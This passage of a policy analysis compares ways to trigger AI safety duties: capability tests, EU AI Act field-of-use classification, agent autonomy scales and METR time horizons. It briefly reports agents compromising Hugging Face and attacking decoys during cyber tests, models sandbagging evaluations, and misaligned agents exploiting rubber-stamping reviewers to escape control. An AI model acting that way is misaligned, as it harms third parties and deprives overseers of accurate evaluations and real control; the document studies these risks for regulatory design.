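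If one company pulls ahead, its competitor is no longer covered, even though the competitor's model is better than any that exists today. If progress stops, the Forum's definition covers nobody, because no new model outperforms the old ones. The definition in *Frontier AI Auditing* still covers developers who match the best model, but it would exempt a follower whose score stayed at 99, because the best models passed that score more than a year earlier. The paper acknowledges that a slowdown would leave very few systems in scope.

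The AI Act's definition depends on which models the regulator counts as "most advanced". Hobbhahn and colleagues would update the benchmarks and threshold every six months to keep pace with those models, and they recognise that some models would then lose their high-impact status. If the regulator kept GPT-4o as the reference, the threshold would stay fixed and cover more models every year.

A dangerous model remains dangerous after a slowdown or a competitor's breakthrough. Like relative compute thresholds, these definitions suit new abilities better than known dangers. For known dangers, a law could use a fixed level such as OpenAI's Critical level.

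### Results that come too late

Capability tests require a trained model, and some abilities may become apparent even later. Recital 111 states that people may understand a model's full range of capabilities better after it reaches the market.

Testing during development solves part of this problem. OpenAI's framework provides for tests during development and before release, and the company held back some larger training runs for future versions of Astra while it set stricter requirements for them. Tests of one version can therefore give warning of risks in the next. But if the first test comes after a large training run has finished, the model may already be in use inside the company or at risk of theft.

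Regulators can also set the level at which duties begin below the level they consider dangerous. The gap has to allow for progress before the next test and for errors in testing:

**Trigger level = dangerous level − expected progress before the next test − likely testing error**

If the best models keep gaining about 0.55 points a year on Ho and colleagues' capability scale, testing every six months would require a margin of about 0.28 points just to cover progress between tests. Monthly testing would reduce this to about 0.05 points.

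The tests themselves can be dangerous. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cyber test called ExploitGym compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later recreated the hardest tasks in a simulation, with decoy targets that a model could attack instead of solving the task. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to access the decoys in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. If a law required containment only after a test had shown a dangerous ability, it would not cover the test itself. Basic security duties should begin earlier, based on training compute or a previous model's test results.

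### Saturated tests and hidden abilities

A test is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that it no longer separates them. Hobbhahn and colleagues call a test saturated when the three most capable models score within one percentage point of the maximum. They thought HumanEval might already be saturated in May 2025, although it is one of the four tests in their formula. Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench has the same limitation, because it does not show how much harder a task the model could have completed.

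*Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, an industry position paper, considers capability tests the best measure of a model but argues that relying on them fully is legally risky because benchmarks become saturated and are often replaced. It proposes tests as an optional alternative to compute thresholds. If developers could choose, however, they could use whichever measure left their model exempt. Updating the tests every six months would be safer, provided the regulator published each change early enough for developers to prepare. Keeping some test questions secret would reduce contamination but make it harder for developers to check in advance whether the rules would cover their models.

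Low scores are harder to interpret because a model might recognise a test and deliberately do badly. OpenAI calls this sandbagging and includes it among the abilities that need more research. Under its framework, testers can either get the model to perform honestly or assume a cautious upper limit on what it could do. If a model completed 30% of a set of tasks normally but 60% after further training to make it try, the tester would use a figure of at least 60%.

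Developers may also get low test scores on purpose. Hobbhahn and colleagues expect reputation to discourage this, because customers would see a low score as a sign of a poor model. That argument works for mathematics and programming but not for biological weapons, where a low score does not drive customers away. They also propose that if a regulator gets substantially better results with the developer's stated method, the regulator's results should prevail. This rule would be useful for dangerous abilities too, but only if the regulator has access to the model and staff who can test it.

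### Test scores and real help to attackers

Even an honest score may not show how much a model would help someone do harm. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, 2026) studied this directly in a randomised trial of 153 novices, who attempted laboratory tasks similar to those involved in producing a virus. One group could use mid-2025 language models, while the other had only the internet. About 5% of the first group and 7% of the second completed the main sequence of tasks, a difference that was not statistically significant.

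The trial suggests that good answers to written questions don't prove that a model makes novices dangerous, but it doesn't show that the models gave no help. Very few people in either group finished, and the group with language models did somewhat better on most of the tasks. When the researchers pooled the results, they estimated that access to the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. If a law covered models that doubled a novice's chance of success, this trial would not allow a regulator to prove that the models were covered or a developer to prove that they weren't.

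Such trials are also too slow to be the trigger for every new model. This one tested mid-2025 models, and its results appeared in February 2026. Regulators could use occasional trials to check how well quicker tests predict the help a model actually gives users, and adjust those tests' thresholds accordingly.

Cybersecurity tests come much closer to the actual harm than a written biology exam does. Testers can give a model real software and check whether it finds a real flaw, as OpenAI's experts did with Astra. They still cannot observe how an attack would go against an organisation that was actively defending itself.

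### Who runs the tests

The developer usually chooses the tests, runs them and interprets the results. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that safety teams may come under pressure to narrow their work or approve a model early to meet a release date. Koessler and colleagues argue that companies should set risk thresholds before they see the risk estimate, because afterwards they have strong incentives to decide that the risk is acceptable. Yet according to Constantin, OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August 2026, after Astra had neared the Critical level. The revision might well make the rules stricter, but a company can change its own policy at such a moment, whereas a statutory threshold would still bind it.

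*Frontier AI Auditing* reports that the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found safety issues before release that developers had missed and then addressed. But private evaluators often depend on the developer for access to future models, which may discourage them from publishing unwelcome findings. The paper suggests that insurers or a fund run by regulators could pay for assessments instead, although it notes there is little evidence on how well these arrangements work.

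Independent testing also has technical limits. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes four levels of assurance and recommends the lowest as a starting point for frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. An auditor could rule out significant deception by the developer at the highest level, but the paper considers the top two levels not yet feasible. A regulator who exempted a model after a basic audit would therefore still be trusting the developer to some extent.

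A test result also describes a model only as it was when tested, with the tools it had then. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that audit findings state the assumptions behind them and lapse when those assumptions no longer hold. It also recommends periodic assessments, with new reviews after major changes or serious incidents. An exemption from the safety burden could work the same way. A developer that tested a model without internet access and later gave it access would have to repeat the tests before relying on the exemption again.

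## The field of use as a trigger

A program that ranks job applicants can keep qualified people out of work. It would still pass a test for dangerous capabilities, because it cannot plan a cyberattack or help anyone grow a virus. A field-of-use trigger covers such a program because of what it is used for, even if it took little compute to build.

Article 6 of the EU AI Act contains a detailed version of this trigger. A system is high-risk if it belongs to certain regulated products or if its provider, the company that puts it on the market, intends it for a listed use. Authorities determine the intended use, which the Act calls the system's "intended purpose", from the provider's instructions, advertising and technical documents. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain how the Commission would apply the article.

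### Products that need safety approval

Article 6(1) builds on the EU product laws in Annex I, which cover goods such as lifts, toys, machinery, medical devices and vehicles. An AI system is high-risk under this route if it meets two conditions:

- The system is a regulated product itself or a safety component of one.
- The product law requires a third-party conformity assessment, in which somebody other than the manufacturer checks the product against the law.

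The European Commission uses home heating to illustrate what counts as a safety component. Software that adjusts the flame in a gas appliance to save fuel is a safety component if its failure could cause an explosion or a build-up of carbon monoxide. Software that learns when a household wants the heating on is not, because its failure would only leave people cold or raise their bills.

These examples use a definition of "safety component" that lawmakers amended in July 2026. According to *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, the old wording was too unclear for providers to apply and risked making too many systems high-risk. Under the recitals, software that solely assists users, improves performance or adds convenience now has no safety function. The Commission will have to check its examples against the new text.

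Some product laws let a manufacturer that follows official technical standards assess its own product instead of having an outside body do it. In the Commission's view, taking that option does not change the system's classification. A high-risk system can therefore reach the market without an outside assessment.

### The eight listed fields

Article 6(2) covers the uses listed in Annex III, which fall into eight fields:

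- Biometrics, such as identifying people at a distance by their faces or inferring their emotions.
- Critical infrastructure, such as road traffic and the supply of water, gas and electricity.
- Education, such as deciding admissions or marking exams.
- Employment, such as selecting applicants or deciding on promotions and dismissals.
- Essential services, such as assessing claims for public benefits, scoring a person's credit or pricing life and health insurance.
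- Law enforcement, such as judging the reliability of evidence or the risk that somebody will reoffend.
- Migration, such as helping officials examine asylum and visa applications.
- Justice and democracy, such as assisting judges or influencing how people vote.

A system in one of these fields is covered only if the annex lists its specific use. A border gate that compares a traveller's face with the photo in their passport is outside the annex's entry on biometrics. If the gate also compares the face with a database of criminals, the European Commission would treat it as remote identification, which is high-risk.

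The list can treat people differently even when they face nearly the same harm. It classes credit-scoring software as high-risk if it scores individuals, but not if it scores only companies. The Commission would also exclude a check on an owner who backs a company's loan, because the company is the main beneficiary. But an owner wrongly judged unreliable could still lose the business.

### The exemption for minor tasks

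Article 6(3) exempts a system with a use in Annex III if the provider intends it for at least one of four limited roles:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting school applications by the year group that the applicant wants to enter.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already finished, for instance by flagging errors.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, such as a teacher's inconsistent grading, without replacing or influencing the person's assessment unless somebody properly reviews it.
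- It prepares for an assessment, for example by finding the legal provisions that an official will need.

The provider judges for itself whether the exemption applies. It must record its reasons before the system goes on the market and enter the system in an EU database. Authorities can overrule the provider, and can fine it if it misclassified the system to avoid the rules.

The European Commission does not add a separate test of whether the system is dangerous. It accepts that a system that meets one of the conditions may still pose some risk. This avoids most of the circularity that affects other exemptions, because the provider has to describe what the system does but does not need a safety case to show that it is harmless.

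Systems that profile people can never use the exemption. Profiling means processing personal data automatically to evaluate something about a person, such as their health, reliability or likely performance at work. Using people's age to predict how long they will stay in a job would be profiling, but grouping them by age or height is not necessarily profiling.

### One hiring tool, step by step

Suppose a company sells software that reads CVs, compares them with a job description and gives each applicant a score out of 100. A recruiter sees the scores and decides whom to interview. The company would classify the software as follows.

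1. It checks that the software is an AI system. The Act's definition requires a system to infer from its input how to produce an output, and software that learned to score CVs from past hiring decisions does this.
2. It looks for a product law in Annex I. None of the products there resembles recruitment software, so Article 6(1) does not apply.
3. It looks for a listed use in Annex III. The employment entry includes analysing job applications and evaluating candidates, so the software is high-risk unless an exemption applies.
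4. It considers the four limited roles. A score is a judgement about the applicant, which goes beyond a procedural or preparatory task.
5. It checks for profiling. The software uses personal data to predict how well somebody would do a job, so the exemption would be unavailable even if step 4 had gone the other way.

The software is therefore high-risk. Small changes to a product can alter the result, as the European Commission's other hiring examples show:

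| Tool | Classification in the draft | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Writes a job description from qualifications that a recruiter has chosen | Exempt | Narrow procedural task |
| Chooses the qualifications itself | High-risk | Affects who can get the job |
| Organises information from CVs in a database that recruiters can search | Exempt | Limited function with no material effect on selection |
| Searches online profiles for set criteria and produces a shortlist | High-risk | Filters candidates |
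| Looks for bias in past hiring decisions, using anonymised data | Exempt | Detects patterns in finished decisions |
| Looks for unusual hiring decisions and evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics | High-risk | Profiles the recruiters |
| Suggests changes to a CV, for the applicant's eyes only | Outside Annex III | The applicant controls it, and it plays no part in the employer's selection |

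The same language model could run all seven tools. The searchable database and the shortlisting tool are also similar, since a recruiter who searches the database for candidates with five years' experience also gets a list of names. The draft calls the database a narrow procedural task but cites the clause for preparatory tasks, so its drafters may also have found the categories hard to distinguish.

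### Human reviewers and linked systems

The European Commission does not accept that a hiring tool is harmless just because a recruiter makes the final choice, since a human reviewer does not change what the tool is for. In its example of software that checks applicants' backgrounds, a person formally reviews each file, but applicants whom the software has flagged may drop out before anyone looks. Human involvement can help show that the software has only a limited role, but the provider cannot get an exemption just by requiring a person to approve the output.

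This rule makes sense for an affirmative safety burden. Human oversight is one of the duties on high-risk systems, and a provider could cite it in a safety case as evidence that errors are caught. If promising oversight were enough to escape the burden, nobody would check whether the reviewers ever disagreed with the software.

The Commission would also judge linked systems together. Suppose one AI agent extracts facts from CVs, another compares them with the vacancy and a third invites the best matches to interviews. The first and third agents might each be exempt if sold alone, but together the three select applicants, so they count as one high-risk system. Without this rule, a provider could avoid the law by splitting its product into small enough parts. A part that is genuinely separate and does not influence the decision can still be exempt.

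These positions are not final. The European Commission published the draft guidelines on 19 May 2026, and the consultation closed in July. Legal 500 reports that the Commission has not yet adopted the final version, and Secure Privacy, a compliance vendor, reports that the Commission plans to do so by the end of 2026. Even the final version will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

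### The delay to 2027 and 2028

Regulation 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the duties on high-risk systems:

| Route | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Regulated products under Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The main reasons for the delay were missing technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities. Providers that follow these standards are presumed to comply with the Act. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems by October 2026, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). Lawmakers defined which systems to cover long before anyone had finished working out how providers should show compliance. Under an affirmative safety burden, the same delay could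 keep products off the market.

In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) calls the changes more cosmetic than real. She thinks the Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the EU has only given itself more time.

The new dates are fixed, so they will not move automatically if the standards are late again. Legal 500 notes that a system on the market before its date comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A private company's hiring tool launched in November 2027 could therefore stay outside the rules for years, while an identical one launched a month later would be covered.

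### How often companies are unsure

In 2023, before the Act was final, the German organisation appliedAI tried to classify 106 AI systems used in companies. It found 18% of them high-risk and 42% low-risk, and could not clearly classify the remaining 40%. The share of high-risk systems in the sample was therefore between 18% and 58%.

Of the 106 systems in the sample, about 19 were high-risk, 45 were low-risk and 42 were unclear. If every company with an unclear system complied as a precaution, the number of systems bearing the burden would rise from 19 to 61. If they all assumed they were exempt, up to 42 high-risk systems would avoid it. The study measured uncertainty rather than error, because no authority or court had ruled on the right answers, and a sample of this size may not represent the market.

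Lawmakers have since clarified some of the wording, so the share of unclear cases may be lower today. But classification still seems hard. The Commission missed its February 2026 deadline for the draft guidelines, and National Law Review reports that an official said beforehand that the guidelines needed more work to provide legal certainty. The part on Annex III alone is about 147 pages long. A small company may need a lawyer to find out whether its product is on the list, an expense that a compute threshold would rarely impose.

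An authority could eventually get better evidence from the database of exempted systems by picking entries at random, classifying them itself and publishing how often providers had been wrong. This would miss providers who had failed to register or had decided that Annex III did not apply to them, so the authority would also need to sample products on the market.

### Colorado's consequential decisions

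Colorado's AI law, enacted in 2024, addressed the same harms differently. It classed a system as high-risk if, in use, the system made a "consequential decision" or was a substantial factor in making one. Such a decision has a material legal or similarly significant effect on a person's access to, or the cost or terms of, education, employment, lending, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance or legal services.

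This test depends on the system's part in a decision more than on the seller's description. If a landlord used a general chatbot to choose tenants, the chatbot could meet the test even if nobody had marketed it for housing. But a developer may not know which decisions its customers will hand over to the system, and lawyers can argue at length about what makes a factor "substantial".

Colorado, like the EU, struggled to put the duties into effect. Legislators failed to agree on a rewrite in 2025 and postponed the start from February to 30 June 2026, which gave them another session to change the law.

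### Models without a single purpose

The main objection to field-based rules is that a general-purpose model has no particular field. The same model can mark essays, write software and assess loan applications, and its developer may not know which of these a customer intends to use it for.

The European Commission would treat high-risk uses as part of a system's intended purpose if the provider presents the system as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude those uses. Excluding hiring in the terms of service would not be enough if the advertisements showed the product ranking applicants.

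Under an affirmative safety burden, this rule would require the provider of a general assistant either to prepare evidence for hiring, lending, exam marking and every other listed use, or to exclude all of those uses throughout its documentation. Most providers would presumably exclude them, which takes some careful editing but does not change what the model can do. A customer who then adapted the system for hiring could take on the provider's duties while knowing much less about how the system was built.

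The objection is stronger for the gravest harms. The Act separates a system's intended purpose from its foreseeable misuse, and no company markets a model for making biological weapons or breaking into banks. A coding assistant that could find unknown flaws in well-protected software would not be high-risk under Annex III for that ability alone. Some harm happens before a model has any customers, as when OpenAI's agents compromised Hugging Face during a test. The EU therefore regulates the most capable general-purpose models separately, whatever people use them for.

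### Harms that depend on context

Other harms come only from how a system is used. If a program wrongly predicts that somebody will dislike a film, that person misses an enjoyable evening at most. The same kind of mistake in a credit score can make them lose a home. A regulator could not tell which mistake matters from the compute behind the program or its general ability.

A compute threshold would miss such systems by a wide margin. Suppose a developer trains a credit-scoring model with 20 adjustable numbers on a million past loans, going through them 100 times. At roughly six operations per number for each loan, training takes about 1.2 × 10^10 FLOP. The Commission's lowest threshold for general-purpose models, 10^23 FLOP, is about eight trillion times higher. A lawmaker who wants to cover unfair lending therefore has little choice but to name lending in the law.

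People who suffer these harms are also poorly placed to prove them. The European Commission's *AI Act* page points out that it is often impossible to find out why an AI system made a decision, so it can be difficult to tell whether someone was unfairly disadvantaged in a job or benefit application. A rejected applicant sees only their own letter, while the provider can compare thousands of results across groups. So the argument that whoever holds the information should bear the burden applies even to a system that could never cause a catastrophe.

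Naming the field of use also makes it clearer what the evidence should cover. For a credit-scoring system, a provider could report how often it rejects people who would have repaid, and whether that rate differs between men and women. Nobody could write an equally specific list of measures for a model that might be used for anything.

Field-based rules can also rely on regulators who already know the sector. A banking supervisor knows what a reasonable credit rejection looks like, and medical device assessors know how a small error can injure a patient. The product route uses this expertise by letting manufacturers add AI risks to the safety procedures they already follow. The 2026 amendments go further by letting the Commission limit AI Act duties where a product law provides equal protection, as *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* explains.

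This advantage depends on regulators having enough staff who understand AI, and the delay shows that many countries were not ready. The amendments also give the Commission's AI Office sole authority over many systems built on the provider's own general-purpose model, with exceptions for some areas that have their own supervisors. If a leading AI company sold a hiring tool built on its own model, the AI Office would probably supervise it and would need to understand recruitment as well as the model.

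## Autonomy as a trigger

Two vehicles with the same field of use can need very different rules if one has a driver and the other does not. In road transport, a vehicle's autonomy already determines whether its manufacturer has to produce a safety case.

### Levels of driving automation

The engineering association SAE International sorts vehicles into six levels, which Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, summarise as follows:

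| SAE level | What the vehicle does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No automated driving | Drives |
| 1 | Assists with a single automated system | Drives |
| 2 | Combines several automated functions | Stays engaged throughout |
| 3 | Handles all driving under certain conditions | Stays ready to take over |
| 4 | Handles all driving under specific conditions | Nothing while those conditions hold |
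| 5 | Handles all driving under all conditions | Nothing |

The main legal line is between level 2 and level 3, the point at which the vehicle takes over the whole task of driving. California's earlier testing rules applied from level 3 upwards. The state approved a comprehensive update on 28 April 2026. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) explains that a manufacturer must test first with a safety driver and then without one before it may apply to deploy vehicles commercially. Each testing phase requires 50,000 miles for light vehicles or 500,000 for heavy ones. The manufacturer must also prepare a structured safety case covering hardware, software and operations.

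Some of these provisions took effect immediately and others are being phased in. The emergency-response duties have applied since 1 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *California Department of Motor Vehicles autonomous vehicle regulations* (2026). Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) notes that robotaxi companies must also meet the state utilities commission's separate requirements, which did not change.

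The United Nations body that harmonises vehicle rules adopted its first regulation for driverless systems on 24 June 2026. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the regulation requires manufacturers to demonstrate safety through a safety-case approach. It applies to any "automated driving system", meaning one that, while active, performs all the functions needed to operate the vehicle (SAE level 3 and above). The January draft set the standard at that of a competent and careful human driver, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026).

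The same meeting adopted a parallel Global Technical Regulation for countries that belong to a different vehicle treaty. It takes effect in each country only once that country writes it into domestic rules (Sidley, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026).

Both regimes impose an affirmative safety burden triggered by autonomy. They are workable largely because driving is one task, so an official can ask who performs it, and because the manufacturer decides the answer when it designs the vehicle. But the trigger misses some unsupervised driving. A level 2 car may steer and brake for hours while its driver is supposed to watch. If the driver stops watching, nobody is supervising the car, and its manufacturer never had to show that it was safe unsupervised.

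### Scales for AI agents

An AI agent is software, built on one or more models, that takes actions such as editing files or buying goods. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its designers mean it to operate without user involvement. They name five levels after the role left to the user:

1. An operator makes the plans and decisions, and the agent helps on request.
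2. A collaborator shares the planning and the work with the agent, and can take over at any time.
3. A consultant gives advice and preferences to an agent that leads the work.
4. An approver hears from the agent only when it is stuck or needs permission for a consequential action.
5. An observer can read the agent's activity log and switch it off, but cannot otherwise intervene.

A statute that borrowed these names would have to specify whose role they describe. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), which compares such scales, includes an older scale in which the AI is the consultant at level 2.

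Feng and colleagues also propose autonomy certificates. A government agency, nonprofit or company would certify the highest autonomy level at which an agent may operate, given its model, prompts, tools and environment. To get a certificate, the developer would submit the agent with an "autonomy case", an argument with evidence that the agent stays at or below the stated level. The certifier would then run its own private tests. A new tool or environment would invalidate the certificate, although a minor change might need only a quick renewal. A law could exempt agents certified at level 3 or below from the full safety case.

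Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate agents from 0 to 5 on each of four dimensions. Their autonomy scale (A) adapts the SAE levels. Efficacy (E) combines how much an agent can change its environment and how consequential that environment is. Goal complexity (GC) rises with the number of subgoals an agent has to balance and put in order, and generality (G) rises with its range of tasks.

Their ratings show why autonomy alone is a poor guide to danger. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with access to tools are both rated A.3 for autonomy. But AlphaGo's efficacy is only E.1, because it can affect nothing except the game, while Claude's is E.3. A law that required a safety case for every system at A.3 would therefore cover AlphaGo.

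### A coding agent on both scales

An agent built on a general-purpose model might write and test code for a company and ask a programmer's permission before its changes go live. It would be at level 4 on Feng and colleagues' scale, because the programmer is an approver.

On the other scale it would plausibly get the same profile that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools:

| Dimension | Rating | Reason |
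|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A.3 | Does most of the work alone but needs a person for critical decisions |
| Efficacy | E.3 | Can make lasting changes, mostly through people who accept its code |
| Goal complexity | GC.4 | Splits a large request into many subgoals and puts them in order |
| Generality | G.3 | Uses a model that handles language, logic and computer tasks |

The efficacy rating is the least certain. The scale distinguishes between simulated environments, physical ones, and those an agent can affect only through people. Live software fits none of these categories well. For example, an agent that can alter a bank's payment system has real effects without controlling physical equipment or relying on a person to act.

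The company could also change the agent's autonomy without touching the model:

| How the company sets up the agent | Feng and colleagues | Kasirzadeh and Gabriel |
|---|---|---|
| Suggests the next line while a programmer types | Level 1 | A.1 |
| Divides a list of tasks with the programmer | Level 2 | A.2 |
| Builds a feature and asks about design choices | Level 3 | A.3 |
| Asks only before changes go live | Level 4 | A.3 |
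| Puts changes live itself, while the programmer can only watch or shut it down | Level 5 | A.4 |

The last row is A.4 instead of A.5 because the agent acts freely only within the company's code.

### Permissions and approvals

A regulator can most easily check an agent's permissions, such as which accounts it can use, how much it can spend and whether it can reach the internet. Companies usually record these in configuration files, so the regulator could read them before the agent runs.

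An agent's permissions alone are not enough to judge its autonomy. Feng and colleagues describe an agent that runs calculations all day without supervision but can use only a calculator, so it has high autonomy and little power to act. An agent with many tools that keeps asking for feedback has low autonomy but considerable power to act. A trigger meant to identify dangerous systems would have to consider both autonomy and power to act.

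A regulator could also measure autonomy by the share of an agent's actions that need approval. Suppose an agent takes 400 actions and needs permission for 8 of them, or 2%. If its developer also made it ask before 72 harmless file reads, the share would rise to 20% without giving anyone more control. Counting only consequential actions would be better, but Feng and colleagues note that an agent may have trouble telling which ones those are.

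They suggest measuring autonomy through an "assisted evaluation":

1. Testers set a required success rate and run the agent on a set of tasks without help.
2. If it falls short, they run it again with a user who only approves or rejects actions.
3. They add more involved kinds of help, round by round, until the agent succeeds.
4. They assign a level according to the help it needed.

The agent's level depends on the required success rate. If an agent completes 70% of its tasks alone and 90% with approvals, it is at level 5 when the requirement is 60% and at level 4 when it is 80%. The level also depends on capability, although Feng and colleagues want to treat autonomy as a separate design choice. A better model in the same product would need less help and so get a higher level. A law would need to treat what the product allows, which the certificate covers, separately from what the agent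 can manage alone, which the evaluation measures.

### METR's time horizon

The best-known measure of what models can do alone comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that an agent works alone for two hours.

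METR times human experts on software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, runs each model six times on each task, and fits a curve to the results. In simplified form:

**Chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)**

Here *t* is the time a human takes to complete a task, *h* is the 50% horizon, and *b* describes how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is two hours and *b* is 1, the model has an 80% chance of completing a 30-minute task and a 20% chance of completing an eight-hour one. A law would therefore have to state a success rate as well as a task length.

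The original paper put the time horizon of the best models, such as OpenAI's o3, at around 110 minutes. By early 2026, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its tasks at the time. To locate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, testers need enough tasks that it often fails. When a model completes most of the longest tasks, that length lies beyond the data, and the estimate depends on the assumed shape of the curve relating success to task length.

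On 20 November 2026 METR published an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models did worse on work that required judgement. When METR had models design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

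Several features of the time horizon would cause trouble in a statute:

- Estimates change when METR changes its method. GPT-5's horizon was first 2 hours 17 minutes, and METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) raised it by 55%, to about three and a half hours. Under a three-hour threshold, the model would have become a covered system without changing at all.
- The human times are uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error as large as the differences between individual testers would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. A measured horizon of 8 hours could then be anywhere from 3.5 to 18. The doubling time was much steadier, moving by less than 10%.
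- Equal multiples of task length are not equal steps in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. A threshold in that range would separate models of almost the same ability.
- A better model can get a lower score. METR (2026) acknowledges that its curve has too few parameters to fit easy and hard tasks separately, so progress on hard tasks can reduce the 80% horizon. In the example above, suppose *h* rises to 2.5 hours and *b* falls to 0.8. The 80% horizon drops from 30 minutes to about 27.

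Another difficulty is that METR doesn't promise to test every important model, and an evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks. In August 2026, METR's list had no estimates for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5.

Success rates on actual work are also much lower than the benchmark suggests. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help, and 35% of four-to-eight-hour ones. Success varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that such data show benchmark horizons badly overstate what AI can do unaided. This criticism is fair if the horizon is read as a measure of ordinary work. But OpenAI's figures are its own estimates for its own staff's tasks, and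 no regulator could repeat the measurement on a competitor's model.

The time horizon measures capability. A regulator could use it to estimate how much a model might accomplish if left alone, but not to determine whether anyone uses the model that way. Its steady trend makes it more useful for deciding when to review a law than whether the law covers a particular model.

### Settings, added tools and empty approvals

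Whoever deploys an agent can choose its level of autonomy, so a developer may not know at release which customers will run it without supervision. Autonomy in this sense is therefore no use as a trigger for duties that begin before training.

Lawmakers could classify each product by the highest level of autonomy it permits, just as a driverless car still counts as driverless when its owner is steering. But that level is hard to limit in software. A customer could write a few lines of code that automatically approve every request the agent makes, turning a level 4 agent into something close to level 5. If the law assumed that customers would do this, it would cover nearly every model able to work alone, and the autonomy trigger would become a capability threshold.

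Kasirzadeh and Gabriel point out that added tools, memory or a new deployment can also greatly change an agent's profile while the underlying model stays the same.

Human approval can also be a formality. A reviewer who receives 400 requests in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each, with no breaks. Feng and colleagues ask how designers can prevent rubber-stamping, and warn that a misaligned agent (one pursuing aims its users don't share) might exploit a bored reviewer to gain more freedom. They offer no data on how often either happens. A regulator could collect some by planting harmful actions among the requests. If reviewers caught only 12 of 20, their approval would be weak evidence of control, and the regulator could classify the agent as if it acted alone. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, a recruiter's sign-off on a hiring tool's choices is already not enough to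 exempt the tool.

### Loss of control and misuse

The case for using autonomy as a trigger rests on one kind of harm, an AI system escaping human control. To escape, a system has to take consequential actions that nobody stops. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel argue that higher autonomy is possible only with weaker or less frequent oversight, so each higher level on their scale leaves fewer chances to intervene. Training compute has no such connection to oversight, because a model's total is the same whether an engineer checks its every action or it runs unattended for a week.

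Autonomy is therefore a more direct proxy for loss of control than compute is, if the agent also has the ability and permissions to do damage. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel consider full autonomy undesirable unless an agent's effects are wholly contained, its capabilities are significantly limited, and its aims are reliably aligned with people's.

Autonomy is a much worse proxy for misuse. Somebody who wants a model's help with a biological weapon will approve every step, and might need only a level 1 assistant. Feng and colleagues make a related point about company safety policies that treat an agent as riskier if it can earn money entirely on its own. An agent that could do the same after a user clicked "approve" would pose similar risks, but an autonomy threshold would miss it.

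### Autonomy in current law

None of the laws with compute thresholds in the EU, California, New York and South Korea covers a general-purpose model on the basis of autonomy alone. However, Annex XIII of the EU AI Act lists a model's level of autonomy among the factors the Commission may weigh when designating it.

So far, mainly voluntary frameworks have adopted the agent scales. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which helps organisations classify the agents they build for themselves, uses the five user roles and calls for stricter governance at higher levels. An organisation can see its own agents' permissions and approval settings, which a regulator would have to get from every deployer.

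## Company size and number of users as triggers

Autonomy is hard to specify in a statute because a customer can change an agent's settings in minutes. The company that trained the underlying model changes more slowly, and three American states now base the extent of its legal duties on its revenue. EU law also considers how many people use a model.

### The case for regulating companies

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace paper, makes the fullest argument for a company trigger. Its sample statute covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion developing broadly capable AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that five to ten American firms are at the frontier.

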